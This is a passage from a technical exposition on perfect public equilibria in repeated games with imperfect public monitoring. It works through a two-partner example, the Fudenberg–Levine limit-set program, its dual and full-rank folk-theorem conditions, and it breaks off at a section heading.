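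A set W that satisfies B(δ, W) = W need not contain all PPE payoffs. In the partnership, the set containing only (0, 0) satisfies this equation at every δ, even when equilibria with other payoffs exist. With a single continuation vector, there is no way to reward work, so both partners shirk and get zero.

To prove that a payoff is impossible, one can apply B repeatedly, starting with the set of all feasible payoffs. Every PPE payoff stays in the set after each round, so a payoff that drops out is not a PPE payoff at this δ. The sets converge to E(δ), and *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* adapts this iteration for computers. Wolitzky notes that E(δ) is compact, so players can reach the highest payoff in it.

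### Forgiving some bad signals

If everyone also sees a random number at the start of each period, players can use it to choose between equilibria and so achieve any weighted average of PPE payoffs. E(δ) is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. To check a closed, bounded and convex set W, it is then enough to decompose its extreme points, which are the points that are not weighted averages of other points in W.

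Tolerant grim trigger uses the random number to soften the punishment in grim trigger. Both partners work as long as the signal is good. After a bad signal, they forgive it with probability φ and keep working. Otherwise they shirk forever.

Let v be each partner's payoff while they are working. A bad signal lowers it by D = (1 − φ)v on average. Shirking raises the probability of a bad signal by 0.3 and gains 1 today, so the partners are willing to work if

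0.3 × δD ≥ 1 − δ.

When both work, a bad signal still comes a tenth of the time, so promise keeping requires

v = 2(1 − δ) + δ(v − 0.1D), or v = 2 − 0.1 × δD/(1 − δ).

The best equilibrium uses the smallest D that deters shirking, so δD/(1 − δ) = 10/3 and v = 2 − 1/3 = 5/3. The probability of forgiveness is φ = (3δ − 2)/δ, which is nonnegative only if δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.9, φ is 7/9 and the continuation payoff after a bad signal is 7/9 × 5/3 = 35/27, as in the earlier calculation.

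To verify this equilibrium, let W be the line segment from (0, 0) to (5/3, 5/3). We can decompose (0, 0) by having both partners shirk, with a continuation payoff of zero after either signal. The earlier calculation shows how to decompose (5/3, 5/3). These two checks prove that every payoff pair on the segment is a PPE payoff at δ = 0.9.

| δ | Probability of forgiving a bad signal | Average number of periods of work | Payoff | Payoff from ordinary grim trigger |
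|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 45 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 495 | 1.67 | 0.18 |

More patient partners can forgive more often, but permanent shirking also hurts them more when it happens, and the two effects cancel. To deter shirking that gains a partner 1 today, a bad signal must lower each partner's expected future payoffs by 10/3, measured in today's payoffs. Mistaken punishments then lower each partner's payoff by an average of 1/3 per period. Neither number depends on δ, so only a better signal can raise the payoff. Wolitzky's general formula for this payoff is v = 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), where p and q are the probabilities of a good signal when both partners work and when one shirks.

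No other equilibrium in which both partners behave alike after every public history gives a higher payoff. If each works with probability x, the same reasoning gives a payoff of at most 4x − 7/3, which is largest at x = 1. Treating the partners differently doesn't help motivate joint work. Moving future payoffs from partner 1 to partner 2 after a bad signal would deter partner 1 from shirking but give partner 2 a reason to shirk.

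The theorem shows that every payoff pair in B(δ, W) is a PPE payoff pair, and B(δ, W) can include pairs outside W. For example, if partner 1 shirks and partner 2 works today, with the same continuation payoffs as before, partner 1 gets 5/3 and partner 2 gets about 1.27. Neither gains by deviating, so this is also a PPE payoff pair at δ = 0.9, although it is not on the line.

### Extreme points and doing without a random draw

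With a public random draw, players need only the extreme points of E(δ) as continuation payoffs. A lottery over extreme points can replace any other continuation vector with the same average, without changing payoffs or incentives. In tolerant grim trigger, the continuation payoff of 35/27 comes from a lottery that gives 5/3 with probability 7/9 and zero otherwise.

Without a random draw, the partners can shirk for a fixed number of periods instead. At δ = 0.9, suppose they shirk for three periods after each bad signal and then work again. Their payoff while working solves

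v = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.9v + 0.1 × 0.729v),

which gives v ≈ 1.61. The drop after a bad signal is about 0.44, and 0.37 is enough to deter shirking. The four payoffs v, 0.9v, 0.81v and 0.729v, one for each stage of the punishment, form a self-generating set. With a two-period punishment the drop would be only 0.32, which is too small. The partners lose about 0.06 compared with tolerant grim trigger because three periods is slightly too harsh.

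This equilibrium uses continuation payoffs between the extremes, which may be unavoidable with finitely many signals and no random draw. If the signal varies continuously, as a market price might, its small variations can replace a random draw. Abreu and colleagues proved that extreme points are then sufficient, which they call the bang-bang property. The blog post *Bang-bang rewards* (2005) quotes Pearce's stronger result that, under certain conditions, an equilibrium that maximises a weighted sum of payoffs must use only extreme points.

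The bang-bang property is most useful when the partners behave alike. Their continuation payoffs then lie on a line segment, so the analyst only has to choose the probability of the better endpoint after each signal. With several players who behave differently, E(δ) can have many extreme points, so the property simplifies the problem less.

### What happens when players become more patient

If E(δ) is convex, it never shrinks as δ rises. To see why, suppose that w decomposes v at δ, and that v and all the continuation payoffs lie in a convex set W. At a higher discount factor δ′, replace each w(y) by

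κ w(y) + (1 − κ) v, where κ = δ(1 − δ′) / [δ′(1 − δ)].

The players follow the old rule with probability κ, and otherwise ignore the signal and keep their current payoff v. Continuation payoffs now carry more weight but vary less, and κ makes these changes cancel exactly. Both conditions therefore still hold, and the new continuation payoffs are in W because W is convex. Applying this to every payoff in E(δ) shows that E(δ) is self-generating at δ′, so it lies inside E(δ′).

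For ordinary grim trigger, raising the discount factor from δ = 2/3 to δ′ = 0.9 gives κ = 2/9. The partners then ignore a bad signal with probability 7/9, so they are playing tolerant grim trigger.

The result is about sets of payoffs, not particular strategies. As δ rises, the payoff from ordinary grim trigger falls, and some other strategies stop being equilibria. Suppose the partners work after a good signal and shirk after a bad one, regardless of what happened earlier. In the running example, this is an equilibrium only at δ = 5/6, with payoffs of 5/3 after a good signal and 1 after a bad one. Less patient partners would shirk after a good signal, while more patient partners would work after a bad one to restore cooperation sooner.

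Levin studies the same strategy in a similar game, where it works only if the discount factor lies between a lower and an upper limit. His conclusion is correct, but two inequalities in the derivation of the upper limit are reversed. Cavounidis and colleagues find that, without a public random draw, the PPE that remain equilibria at all high discount factors generically involve only pure action profiles or stage-game Nash equilibria.

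The payoff set may stop growing as players become more patient, even when it can't shrink. *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame, 2013) studies games in which total payoffs are highest when only one player uses a resource at a time. With two players, raising the discount factor beyond a certain threshold below 1 adds no efficient PPE payoffs. Two signals are enough to sustain efficient payoffs because players take turns instead of cooperating at the same time.

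*Solving Payoff Sets of Perfect Public Equilibria* (Du, 2012) computes the whole set of equilibrium payoffs at every δ for a market with two long-run firms and consumers who each buy only once. Consumers trust one firm at a time and may switch firms or stop buying after a low-quality product. With public randomisation, the set of the firms' payoffs is either a single point or a pentagon, and it grows in steps as δ rises. The trusted firm's highest payoff is the same in every pentagon, but greater patience helps the waiting firm because trust can pass between the firms more times.

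### When convexity fails

E(δ) need not be convex when players have no public random draw. Yamamoto (2010), in *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games*, gives an example in which the set of subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs is not convex, however large δ is. The set of pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs in the example also does not always grow with δ, so a payoff that players can sustain at one discount factor may not be sustainable at a higher one.

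*On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) shows that when actions are observed, patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs without public randomization. The set of payoffs they can sustain this way at a given δ still need not be convex, because different payoffs may require different levels of patience.

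The random draw also has to be public. Prokopovych and Smith (2003) study repeated games with observed actions in which a device gives players both public and private information. In these games, the set of equilibrium payoffs need not be convex, even though the stage game's set of correlated equilibrium payoffs is convex.

### Better signals

Better public signals also enlarge the payoff set. One signal is better than another if someone who sees only the first could produce the second, called a garbling, by adding random errors. Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that the set of pure-strategy sequential equilibrium payoffs expands when players see the original signal instead of its garbling.

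Wolitzky gives the corresponding result for PPE, assuming that the payoff set under the garbled signal is convex. Let w′ give the continuation payoffs after each garbled signal. After each original signal, players can use the average of w′ over the garbled signals it could produce. Each action then has the same expected continuation payoffs as it did under the garbled signal, so incentives don't change. The averages are in the payoff set because it is convex.

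Suppose the partners see only a copy of their signal, and the copy is wrong a tenth of the time. They then see a good signal with probability 0.82 if both work and 0.58 if one shirks. If expected stage-game payoffs stay the same, tolerant grim trigger gives 2 − 0.18/0.24 = 1.25 instead of 1.67, and it requires δ ≥ 0.77 instead of δ ≥ 0.67. The theorem does not rank two signals if neither is a garbling of the other.

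### Adding a state

In a stochastic game, each state ω needs its own set W(ω). Every payoff vector in W(ω) must be decomposable using today's payoffs in state ω and, for each signal and next state ω′, a continuation vector from W(ω′). If all the sets are bounded and satisfy this condition, the same proof shows that each W(ω) contains only PPE payoffs of the game that starts in ω.

The result about patience does not extend to stochastic games, even with a public random draw. Its proof relies on players being able to ignore the signal and keep their current payoff v, but v may not be available in the next state. For example, a single player might receive 1 in the first period and then move permanently to a state that pays zero. Her only possible payoff from the first state is 1 − δ, so the payoff she gets at one discount factor is impossible at any other.

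## Computing the patient limit of a repeated game

Checking that a set is self-generating proves that players can sustain its payoffs, but someone first has to guess the set, and the right guess changes with δ. Fudenberg and Levine (1994), in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, replaced the guess with a calculation. For each way of weighting the players' payoffs, they solve a one-period problem for the highest weighted payoff that incentives allow. These maximum values define a set M that does not depend on δ. Every PPE payoff vector lies in M, however patient the players are. If M has as many dimensions as there are players, the set of PPE payoffs converges to M as δ approaches 1.

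### The procedure

A direction λ is a list of weights, one for each player, and weights can be negative. In the partnership, the direction (1, 1) measures the partners' total payoff, and maximizing in the direction (0, −1) finds partner 2's lowest payoff. Most papers scale λ to length one, but only the ratios of the weights matter, so whole numbers are easier to use.

1. Fix a direction λ and an action profile α, which may be randomised.
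2. Find the highest weighted payoff λ·v = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … that α can produce today if no continuation payoff vector has a higher weighted payoff than v. This is k(α, λ).
3. Maximise over all action profiles. The result is the score k(λ).
4. Keep the payoff vectors v with λ·v ≤ k(λ). They form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a line (or of a plane, with three players).
5. Repeat this for every direction. M is the set of vectors that belong to all the half-spaces.

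The restriction in step 2 follows from the recursion. Suppose v is the PPE payoff vector that lies furthest out in direction λ. Its continuation payoffs are also PPE payoffs, so none of them can lie further out in that direction than v. The program imposes this consequence of self-generation but no other restriction based on the shape of the payoff set.

Leaving out directions in step 5 can only make the set too large. A single direction is therefore enough to prove that a payoff is impossible, but proving that patient players can sustain a payoff requires checking every direction.

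### Why δ drops out

In terms of continuation payoffs w(y), step 2 maximises λ·v subject to promise keeping, incentive compatibility and λ·w(y) ≤ λ·v for every signal y. The discount factor appears in the first two conditions. To remove it, define

x_i(y) = δ (w_i(y) − v_i) / (1 − δ), so that w_i(y) = v_i + (1 − δ) x_i(y) / δ.

Promise keeping then becomes

v_i = (1 − δ) u_i(α) + δ v_i + (1 − δ) Σ π(y|α) x_i(y).

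Moving δv_i to the left and dividing by 1 − δ leaves no δ. The same steps work for incentive compatibility, and λ·w(y) ≤ λ·v becomes λ·x(y) ≤ 0. The program is therefore to choose v and x to maximise λ·v subject to

- v_i = u_i(α) + Σ π(y|α) x_i(y) for every player i,
- v_i ≥ u_i(a_i, α₋ᵢ) + Σ π(y|a_i, α₋ᵢ) x_i(y) for every player i and action a_i,
- λ·x(y) ≤ 0 for every signal y.

For a given α and λ, the objective and constraints are linear in v and x, so any linear programming software can solve the problem. The partnership has six unknowns, two for v and four for x.

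The variable x_i(y) works like a transfer to player i after signal y, measured in today's payoffs. A patient player responds to small changes in her continuation payoff, because she receives it for a long time. A transfer of 10/3 to a partner requires her continuation payoff to rise by 0.37 at δ = 0.9, but by only 0.034 at δ = 0.99.

If λ·x(y) = 0, the payments after y transfer value between players at the exchange rate set by the weights. If λ·x(y) < 0, the players destroy weighted value after y, for example by all shirking for a while. They can never create weighted value, because v is already as far as they can get in direction λ. Wolitzky compares the program to a static contracting problem in which players can make transfers or burn money, but nobody adds money from outside.

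This reading gives quick bounds. Weighting promise keeping by λ and adding up over players gives

λ·v = λ·u(α) + Σ π(y|α) λ·x(y) ≤ λ·u(α).

A profile's score is therefore at most its weighted stage-game payoff, and it equals that payoff when transfers alone provide the incentives. So M contains only feasible payoffs. In the direction that puts weight −1 on player i and 0 on everyone else, payments to her can't be negative. She then gets at least what her best response earns today, which is at least her minmax payoff. M also contains the payoffs of every stage-game Nash equilibrium, since these equilibria need no payments.

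### The partnership

In the running example, shirking gains a partner 1 today and lowers the probability of a good signal by 0.3, whatever the other partner does. The payments affect partner i's choice only through the difference d_i = x_i(good) − x_i(bad), which is the reward for a good signal. Partner i is willing to work if d_i is at least 10/3 and to shirk if d_i is at most 10/3, and randomises only if d_i is exactly 10/3.

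For each profile, the program now chooses only the two rewards, d₁ and d₂. Let D = λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ be their weighted sum. If the partners can make D zero, transfers between them are enough. Otherwise, they must destroy D after a bad signal if D is positive, or |D| after a good signal if D is negative. The score is the weighted stage-game payoff minus the expected amount destroyed.

The direction (2, 1) counts partner 1's payoff double. If both work, the weighted payoff is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. Both rewards must be at least 10/3, so D is at least 10. A bad signal comes a tenth of the time, so the partners lose 1 in weighted payoff on average, and the score is 5. If only partner 2 works, the weighted payoff is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. She needs a reward of 10/3, but partner 1's reward can be negative, since he is meant to shirk. Setting it to −5/3 makes D zero. After a bad signal, payoff then shifts from partner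 2 to partner 1 without reducing the weighted total, so this profile also scores 5.

The same calculation gives the following scores.

| Profile | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −5) | (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 10/3 | 5 | 5/3 | −8 | −5 |
| Only partner 2 works | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Only partner 1 works | 2 | 1 | −7/3 | −16 | −3 |
| Both shirk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score k(λ)** | **10/3** | **5** | **3** | **0** | **0** |

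The directions (2, 1) and (1, −5) and their mirror images determine M:

2v₁ + v₂ ≤ 5, v₁ + 2v₂ ≤ 5, v₁ ≤ 5v₂ and v₂ ≤ 5v₁.

These inequalities describe a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (25/11, 5/11), (5/3, 5/3) and (5/11, 25/11). Two profiles reach the score on each edge:

| Edge of M | Direction | Profiles that reach the score |
|---|---|---|
| (5/3, 5/3) to (25/11, 5/11) | (2, 1) | Both work; only partner 2 works |
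| (25/11, 5/11) to (0, 0) | (1, −5) | Only partner 2 works; both shirk |
| (5/3, 5/3) to (5/11, 25/11) | (1, 2) | Both work; only partner 1 works |
| (5/11, 25/11) to (0, 0) | (−5, 1) | Only partner 1 works; both shirk |

We still have to check that no other direction cuts off part of the quadrilateral. When both weights are positive, k(λ) is at least the weighted value of each of the points (5/3, 5/3), (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The corner (25/11, 5/11) lies on the line between the first two points, so its weighted value is at most k(λ), and the same holds for its mirror image. When both weights are negative or zero, k(λ) is at least 0, and no corner has a positive weighted value. That leaves directions such as (1, −b) with b positive, where k(λ) is 3 + b if b is at most 1, and otherwise the larger of 5 − b and 0. No corner's weighted value exceeds k(λ) in these directions either.

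Randomising adds nothing. Suppose the partners work with probabilities x₁ and x₂ strictly between 0 and 1, so that both rewards are 10/3. If λ₁ + λ₂ is positive, the score is

4λ₂x₁ + 4λ₁x₂ − (7/3)(λ₁ + λ₂),

and if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative, it is λ₁(1 + 4x₂) + λ₂(1 + 4x₁). Both formulas are linear in each probability, so they are highest when each partner either works or shirks for certain. In the four directions that determine M, these highest values are 5 and 0, the same as before. If only one partner randomises, the score in these directions is again no higher.

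### What the partners lose

M covers about 57% of the area of the feasible and individually rational set and misses all of that set's corners except (0, 0).

The partners cannot sustain the efficient payoffs (2, 2) because a bad signal is equally strong evidence against each of them, so transfers between them cannot motivate both to work. They must instead destroy value after bad signals, some of which occur even when both work. The direction (1, 1) limits their total payoff to 10/3, compared with 4 at the efficient point. Tolerant grim trigger reaches this limit, so no PPE, even an asymmetric one, gives a higher total.

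The corner (8/3, 0) disappears for another reason. It requires partner 2 to work often for partner 1's benefit while getting nothing herself. To motivate her, her continuation payoff must be 10/3 higher after a good signal than after a bad one. If it is already as low as possible after a bad signal, the players can create this gap only by raising it after a good one. A good signal has probability 0.6, so this reward is worth 2 to her on average. Working lowers her current payoff by 1, so she gains 1 on balance.

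Partner 1 gets 3 today. His own reward for a good signal can be at most 10/3, because a larger one would make him want to work too. That reward is worth at most 2 to him. He gets at most 5 for each 1 that partner 2 gets, so the lower edge of M is the line v₁ = 5v₂. Partner 2's payoff has a negative weight in this direction, so the "destroyed" value goes to her.

The payoff vector that solves the program need not be in M. In the calculation for partner 2, the solution is (5, 1), which isn't feasible in the partnership. Only its weighted value matters, and the line of vectors with that value passes through M. Adding the same transfer to x after both signals moves v along this line without changing incentives.

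Both losses come from the signal and remain however patient the players are. If the signals could show which partner had probably shirked, transfers could replace some of the destruction. The full-rank conditions in the next section ensure this. Fudenberg and Levine's 1994 paper also has an investment game in which two competing capitalists may both be worse off if their firms merge and they split the profits.

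### Why no PPE payoff lies outside M

The first half of the theorem holds at every δ and needs no assumption about dimension. Suppose a PPE payoff vector, or a weighted average of such vectors, lies outside M. Then its weighted value exceeds k(λ) in some direction λ, and so does that of at least one PPE payoff vector. Because E(δ) is compact, it contains a vector v with the highest weighted value in that direction, and λ·v > k(λ).

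Since E(δ) is self-generating, some action profile and continuation payoffs w(y) in E(δ) decompose v. No payoff in E(δ) has a higher weighted value than v, so converting w to x gives a solution that satisfies every condition in the program. Therefore k(λ) is at least λ·v, which is a contradiction.

Someone who claims that the two partners can average 1.8 each, for example, is wrong at every discount factor, because the total of 3.6 exceeds 10/3. (The claim could still be true of equilibria in private strategies, which M does not bound.)

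### Why patient players can reach almost all of M

For the second half, suppose M has full dimension, so that it has an interior. Let W be a closed convex set inside this interior whose boundary is smooth, without corners or sharp bends. We need to show that W is self-generating when δ is high enough. Since W can be as close to M as we like, the PPE payoffs then fill M in the limit.

Take a point v on the boundary of W, and let λ be the direction that points straight out of W at v. Because v lies inside M, its weighted value is below k(λ). The program therefore has a solution with an action profile α, payments x*(y) and a payoff vector v* whose weighted value is higher than that of v. Now change all the payments by the same amount:

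x(y) = x*(y) + v − v*.

A constant change affects no one's incentives, and α now produces v instead of v*. It also makes λ·x(y) strictly negative after every signal, at most −ε for some positive ε. The continuation payoffs that decompose v at discount factor δ are

w(y) = v + (1 − δ) x(y) / δ.

The continuation payoffs w(y) are inside the half-space that touches W at v, but they must also be inside W, whose boundary curves away from the tangent line at v. The distance from v to w(y) and the depth of w(y) below the tangent line are both proportional to (1 − δ)/δ. But near v, a smooth boundary drops below its tangent line only in proportion to the square of the distance from v. When δ is close to 1, this drop is much smaller than the depth of w(y), so every w(y) is in W.

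At a depth of order 1 − δ below the tangent line, W extends sideways by order √(1 − δ), while the players need to move continuation payoffs only by order 1 − δ. For a disc of radius 1/2, a depth of 0.01 leaves room for about 0.1 on either side, and a depth of 0.0001 leaves room for about 0.01. When the depth falls by a factor of 100, the required movement falls by the same factor, but the room falls only by a factor of 10. This is why transfers of continuation payoffs become as good as transfers of money for patient players. Wolitzky traces the insight to Matsushima as well as to Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin.

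The partnership game gives a numerical example. The disc with centre (1, 1) and radius 1/2 is inside M, and its boundary point in direction (2, 1) is v ≈ (1.45, 1.22). Suppose only partner 2 works, so v* = (3, −1), with payments (−2/3, 4/3) after a good signal and (1, −2) after a bad one. These are pure transfers because each pair sums to zero with weights 2 and 1. Adding v − v* to each pair gives payments of about (−2.22, 3.56) after a good signal and (−0.55, 0.22) after a bad one.

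At δ = 0.9, the continuation payoffs after a good signal are (1.20, 1.62), which lie 0.65 from the centre, outside the disc. At δ = 0.99 they are (1.42, 1.26), which lie 0.498 from the centre, just inside. The continuation payoffs after a bad signal are inside at both discount factors. These payments support the point whenever δ exceeds about 0.978, although other profiles or payments might allow a lower value.

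So far each boundary point may need its own δ, but Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 version finds a single value for the whole set. The continuation payoffs for v are strictly inside W, so shifting them all together slightly in any direction keeps them in W and produces every payoff vector in a small neighbourhood of v at the same δ. Because W is compact, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover its boundary. Because W is convex, the highest of the corresponding discount factors works for all of them, as does any higher one.

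A point v inside W is easier to handle. The players choose a stage-game Nash equilibrium with payoffs u today and continue with v + (1 − δ)(v − u)/δ whatever the signal. Nobody gains by deviating, and at a high enough δ this continuation vector is close enough to v to lie in W. Neighbourhoods cover these points in the same way, so W is self-generating and all its vectors are PPE payoffs.

This argument uses no public random draw. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, confirms that the result holds with or without one.

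The proof needs M to have an interior, because otherwise no smooth set of full dimension fits inside it. If M has no interior, it is still an upper bound, but it may be too large, and the analyst must run the program again in a space with fewer dimensions. In the partnership, there are two players and M has two dimensions, so it has an interior and is the limit.

The theorem does not show how fast the payoff set grows. It also does not guarantee that players can exactly reach a particular corner of M at some δ below 1, although the partners do reach (5/3, 5/3).

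### Checking a score from the other side

To show that a score is at least some number, it is enough to find payments that achieve it. To show that it is no higher, an analyst can combine the program's conditions so that the payments cancel. For the profile in which both partners work, the conditions for partner i are

v_i = 2 + 0.9x_i(good) + 0.1x_i(bad) and v_i ≥ 3 + 0.6x_i(good) + 0.4x_i(bad).

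Taking 4/3 of the first and subtracting 1/3 of the second gives

v_i ≤ 5/3 + x_i(good).

For any positive weights λ₁ and λ₂, we can multiply partner i's inequality by λ_i and add the two inequalities. The weighted payments after a good signal sum to at most zero, so λ·v ≤ (5/3)(λ₁ + λ₂).

When only partner 2 works, similar combinations give v₁ ≤ 5 + x₁(bad) and v₂ ≥ 1 + x₂(bad). Subtracting five times the second from the first gives v₁ − 5v₂ ≤ 0, because the payments after a bad signal, weighted by (1, −5), sum to at most zero. The same numbers, 5 and 1, determine the slope of the lower edge.

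Finding the tightest such combination is called the dual problem in linear programming. For any program with a finite maximum, the tightest combination gives exactly that maximum. The unknowns in the dual are the multipliers on each player's conditions, and the payments no longer appear. The multipliers must leave every player with the same nonnegative coefficient on each signal's payments, so that λ·x(y) ≤ 0 can remove those payments.

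*On the limit perfect public equilibrium payoff set* (Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille, 2014) gives a dual characterisation of the limit set for repeated games and a class of stochastic games. This implies that the limit set for PPE in pure strategies is a convex polytope, a set with finitely many flat faces, like the quadrilateral above.

This follows from the dual. For a given pure profile and pattern of positive, negative and zero weights, the feasible multipliers don't depend on the sizes of the weights. The optimal ones can always come from a finite list, so the score is the smallest of finitely many linear functions of λ. Because there are also finitely many pure profiles and sign patterns, the directions fall into finitely many groups, with k(λ) linear on each, and only the directions at the edges of these groups can matter. Cavounidis and colleagues note that an analyst then has to solve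 only finitely many programs.

With randomised actions, there are infinitely many profiles, each with its own multipliers, and the boundary of M can be curved. *On the Limit Equilibrium Payoff Set in Repeated and Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille, 2012) gives a two-player game in which the limit set is not a polytope.

### When randomising helps

Cavounidis and colleagues apply the program to the variant of the partnership used earlier, with good-signal probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Randomised actions raise the partners' highest total payoff from 2 to about 2.08, as found earlier, and each partner's share is exactly (7 − √15)/3. Occasional shirking directly lowers the partners' payoffs, but it makes the signal more informative about the other partner, so they can use smaller rewards. The limit set is still a polygon here.

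But the lower corners of their sets are wrong. For pure strategies they give a triangle with corners (0, 0), (7/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 7/4), in which neither partner gets more than seven times as much as the other. Suppose patient partners can sustain (1.3, 0.2), which is inside this triangle. Suppose also that only partner 2 works today. After a bad signal both partners get zero, and after a good one they get a lottery between (1.3, 0.2) and zero, with odds that make partner 2 just willing to work. Partner 1 still prefers to shirk. Their payoffs are then about 10.4(1 − δ) and 0.14(1 − δ), a ratio of 73 to 1. This PPE payoff pair is outside the triangle, but the theorem rules out such pairs if the triangle is correct.

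The program gives v₁ ≤ 77v₂ instead of v₁ ≤ 7v₂. When only partner 2 works, the dual bounds are v₁ ≤ 11 + x₁(bad) and v₂ ≥ 1/7 + x₂(bad), and the ratio of 11 to 1/7 is 77. The correct corners for pure strategies are therefore (0, 0), (77/39, 1/39) and (1/39, 77/39). The set for randomised actions contains this triangle, so its published lower edges are also too high. The error doesn't affect the upper edges or the comparison between 2 and 2.08.

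A computer search over randomised profiles can go wrong because k(α, λ) can jump. In the original partnership, the profile in which only partner 2 works scores 5 in direction (2, 1). If partner 1 also works with a small probability η, he must be indifferent, so his reward has to be 10/3 instead of −5/3. Transfers then no longer suffice, and the score falls to 1 + 4η. A grid that leaves out the pure profiles would therefore miss the score of 5. A profile can also score less than the profiles near it. Fudenberg and Levine note that half-spaces are unbounded, so the payments may grow without limit as α approaches some profile. The maximum in step 3 may then be a value that the players can approach but not reach.

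### Short-run players

If some players play for only one period, such as customers who each buy once from a long-lived firm, step 3 may use only action profiles in which each of them plays a static best response. Promises about the future can't influence these players, so v, x and λ cover only the long-run players. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, show that this changes both the feasible payoffs and the minmax payoffs, since short-run players will not carry out a punishment that lowers their own payoff today. The presence of short-run players can also make randomising essential. In an example from Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 version, a long-run player earns 4 or 2 from her two actions when her opponent makes the choice she wants, and he makes it only if she randomises. If he could check her probabilities, she could earn 3 by choosing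 each action half the time. If he sees only her actions, she will randomise only if she is indifferent between them. When λ points in her direction, the program allows punishments but not rewards, so she can earn no more than the worse action gives, which is 2. If he sees only a noisy signal of her action, she is sometimes punished even after choosing the worse action, so her limit payoff falls below 2, though it returns to 2 as the noise vanishes.

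### Unequal patience

The change of variable requires all players to have the same discount factor. Suppose partner 1 is less patient than partner 2, and the direction is (1, 1). Moving K from partner 1's continuation payoff to partner 2's leaves the continuation total unchanged. But partner 1 cares less about the future, so today's total rises by (δ₂ − δ₁)K. The program puts no limit on K, so the score is infinite and the half-space excludes no payoffs.

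In the actual game, the extent of the equilibrium payoff set limits K, and this extent cannot be determined from a single direction. Sugaya therefore adds the condition that v must belong to a candidate set, calculates a new set from the resulting scores, and looks for the largest set that this operation leaves unchanged. This set bounds the PPE payoffs when the players' relative patience stays fixed. It is also their limit if M for equal discount factors has full dimension. The limit set can include payoffs that are not feasible in the stage game, because players can trade over time so that the impatient ones receive their favourite outcomes first.

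## Testing whether every individually rational payoff can be sustained

With better signals, the partners might not have to destroy value, and the limit set M might be the whole feasible and individually rational set. The 1994 folk theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues gives conditions on the signal probabilities that guarantee this. An analyst can check them by finding the rank of a few matrices, without solving the score program in every direction.

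### The two matrices

For an action profile α, player i's matrix P_i has one row for each of her actions and one column for each signal. The row for action a_i lists the signal probabilities π(y|a_i, α₋ᵢ) when she chooses a_i and the others follow α. The profile has individual full rank for player i if the rows of P_i are linearly independent. Any two different ways of randomising over her actions then lead to different signal probabilities.

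For a pair of players, stack one matrix on top of the other. When both partners in the running example are supposed to work, this gives:

| | Good signal | Bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1 works** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Partner 2 works** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Partner 2 shirks** | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first and third rows are the same because both describe what happens when nobody deviates. In every game, averaging player i's rows with the probabilities in α_i gives the signal probabilities under α, and so does averaging player j's rows with the probabilities in α_j. The rows therefore always satisfy at least one linear relation, so the rank is at most the sum of the two players' numbers of actions, minus one.

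A profile has pairwise full rank for players i and j if the rank reaches this maximum. The relation just described is then the only linear relation among the rows, so no deviation by player i produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by player j. Pairwise full rank implies individual full rank for both players, because a relation among one player's rows alone would be a second relation.

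In the partnership, each partner has two actions, so pairwise full rank requires a rank of 3. The signal is binary, so the matrix has two columns and its rank is at most 2. The partnership therefore fails the condition at every profile, as does any game with two players, two actions each and a binary signal. Two firms with ten output levels each would need at least 19 possible signals.

### Running the test

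1. Check that the feasible and individually rational set has as many dimensions as there are players.
2. List the pure action profiles whose payoffs are corners of the feasible set. At each of them, check pairwise full rank for every pair of players.
3. For each player i, find a profile in which the others hold her to her minmax payoff and she plays a best response. Check individual full rank there for every player except i.

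If the game passes all three steps, M is the whole feasible and individually rational set. Each payoff vector in its interior is then a PPE payoff whenever the discount factor is high enough. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) state the theorem in nearly this form in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*. Sugaya assumes pairwise full rank at every pure profile, which is more than step 2 requires but removes the need to find the corners.

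### From full rank to transfers

Let g_i(a_i) = u_i(a_i, α₋ᵢ) − u_i(α) be what player i gains today by choosing a_i instead of following α. To make her indifferent among all her actions, the payments x_i must satisfy

Σ π(y|a_i, α₋ᵢ) x_i(y) = −g_i(a_i) for every action a_i.

Each row of P_i gives one equation. If the rows are linearly independent, the equations have a solution whatever the gains are. A profile with individual full rank for every player is therefore enforceable, even if players randomise.

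These payments may destroy value. To avoid this in a direction λ with at least two nonzero weights, let another player j fund player i's payments at the exchange rate set by the weights. When player i receives x_i(y), player j receives −(λ_i/λ_j) x_i(y), so the weighted sum is zero. We also don't want the funding to affect player j's choice, so we require

Σ π(y|a_j, α₋ⱼ) x_i(y) = 0 for every action a_j.

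The payments x_i must now satisfy the equations for both players. By the relation described above, the average of player i's left sides under α_i equals the average of player j's left sides under α_j. The right sides satisfy the same relation, because player i's gains average to zero under α_i and player j's right sides are all zero. Under pairwise full rank, this is the only relation the right sides must satisfy, so a solution exists.

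We can do this for each player with a nonzero weight, choosing another such player as funder, and add up the payments. Each player's own payments make her indifferent, and the amounts she pays or receives as a funder average zero whatever she does. Players with zero weight can receive any payments. Each player i's expected payoff is then u_i(α), and the weighted payments sum to zero after every signal. The profile therefore achieves its highest possible score, λ·u(α). Because some corner of the feasible set maximises λ·u, step 2 ensures that k(λ) reaches the feasible maximum. Wolitzky reaches the same conclusion by first proving it for directions with two nonzero weights.

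### Rewarding or punishing one player

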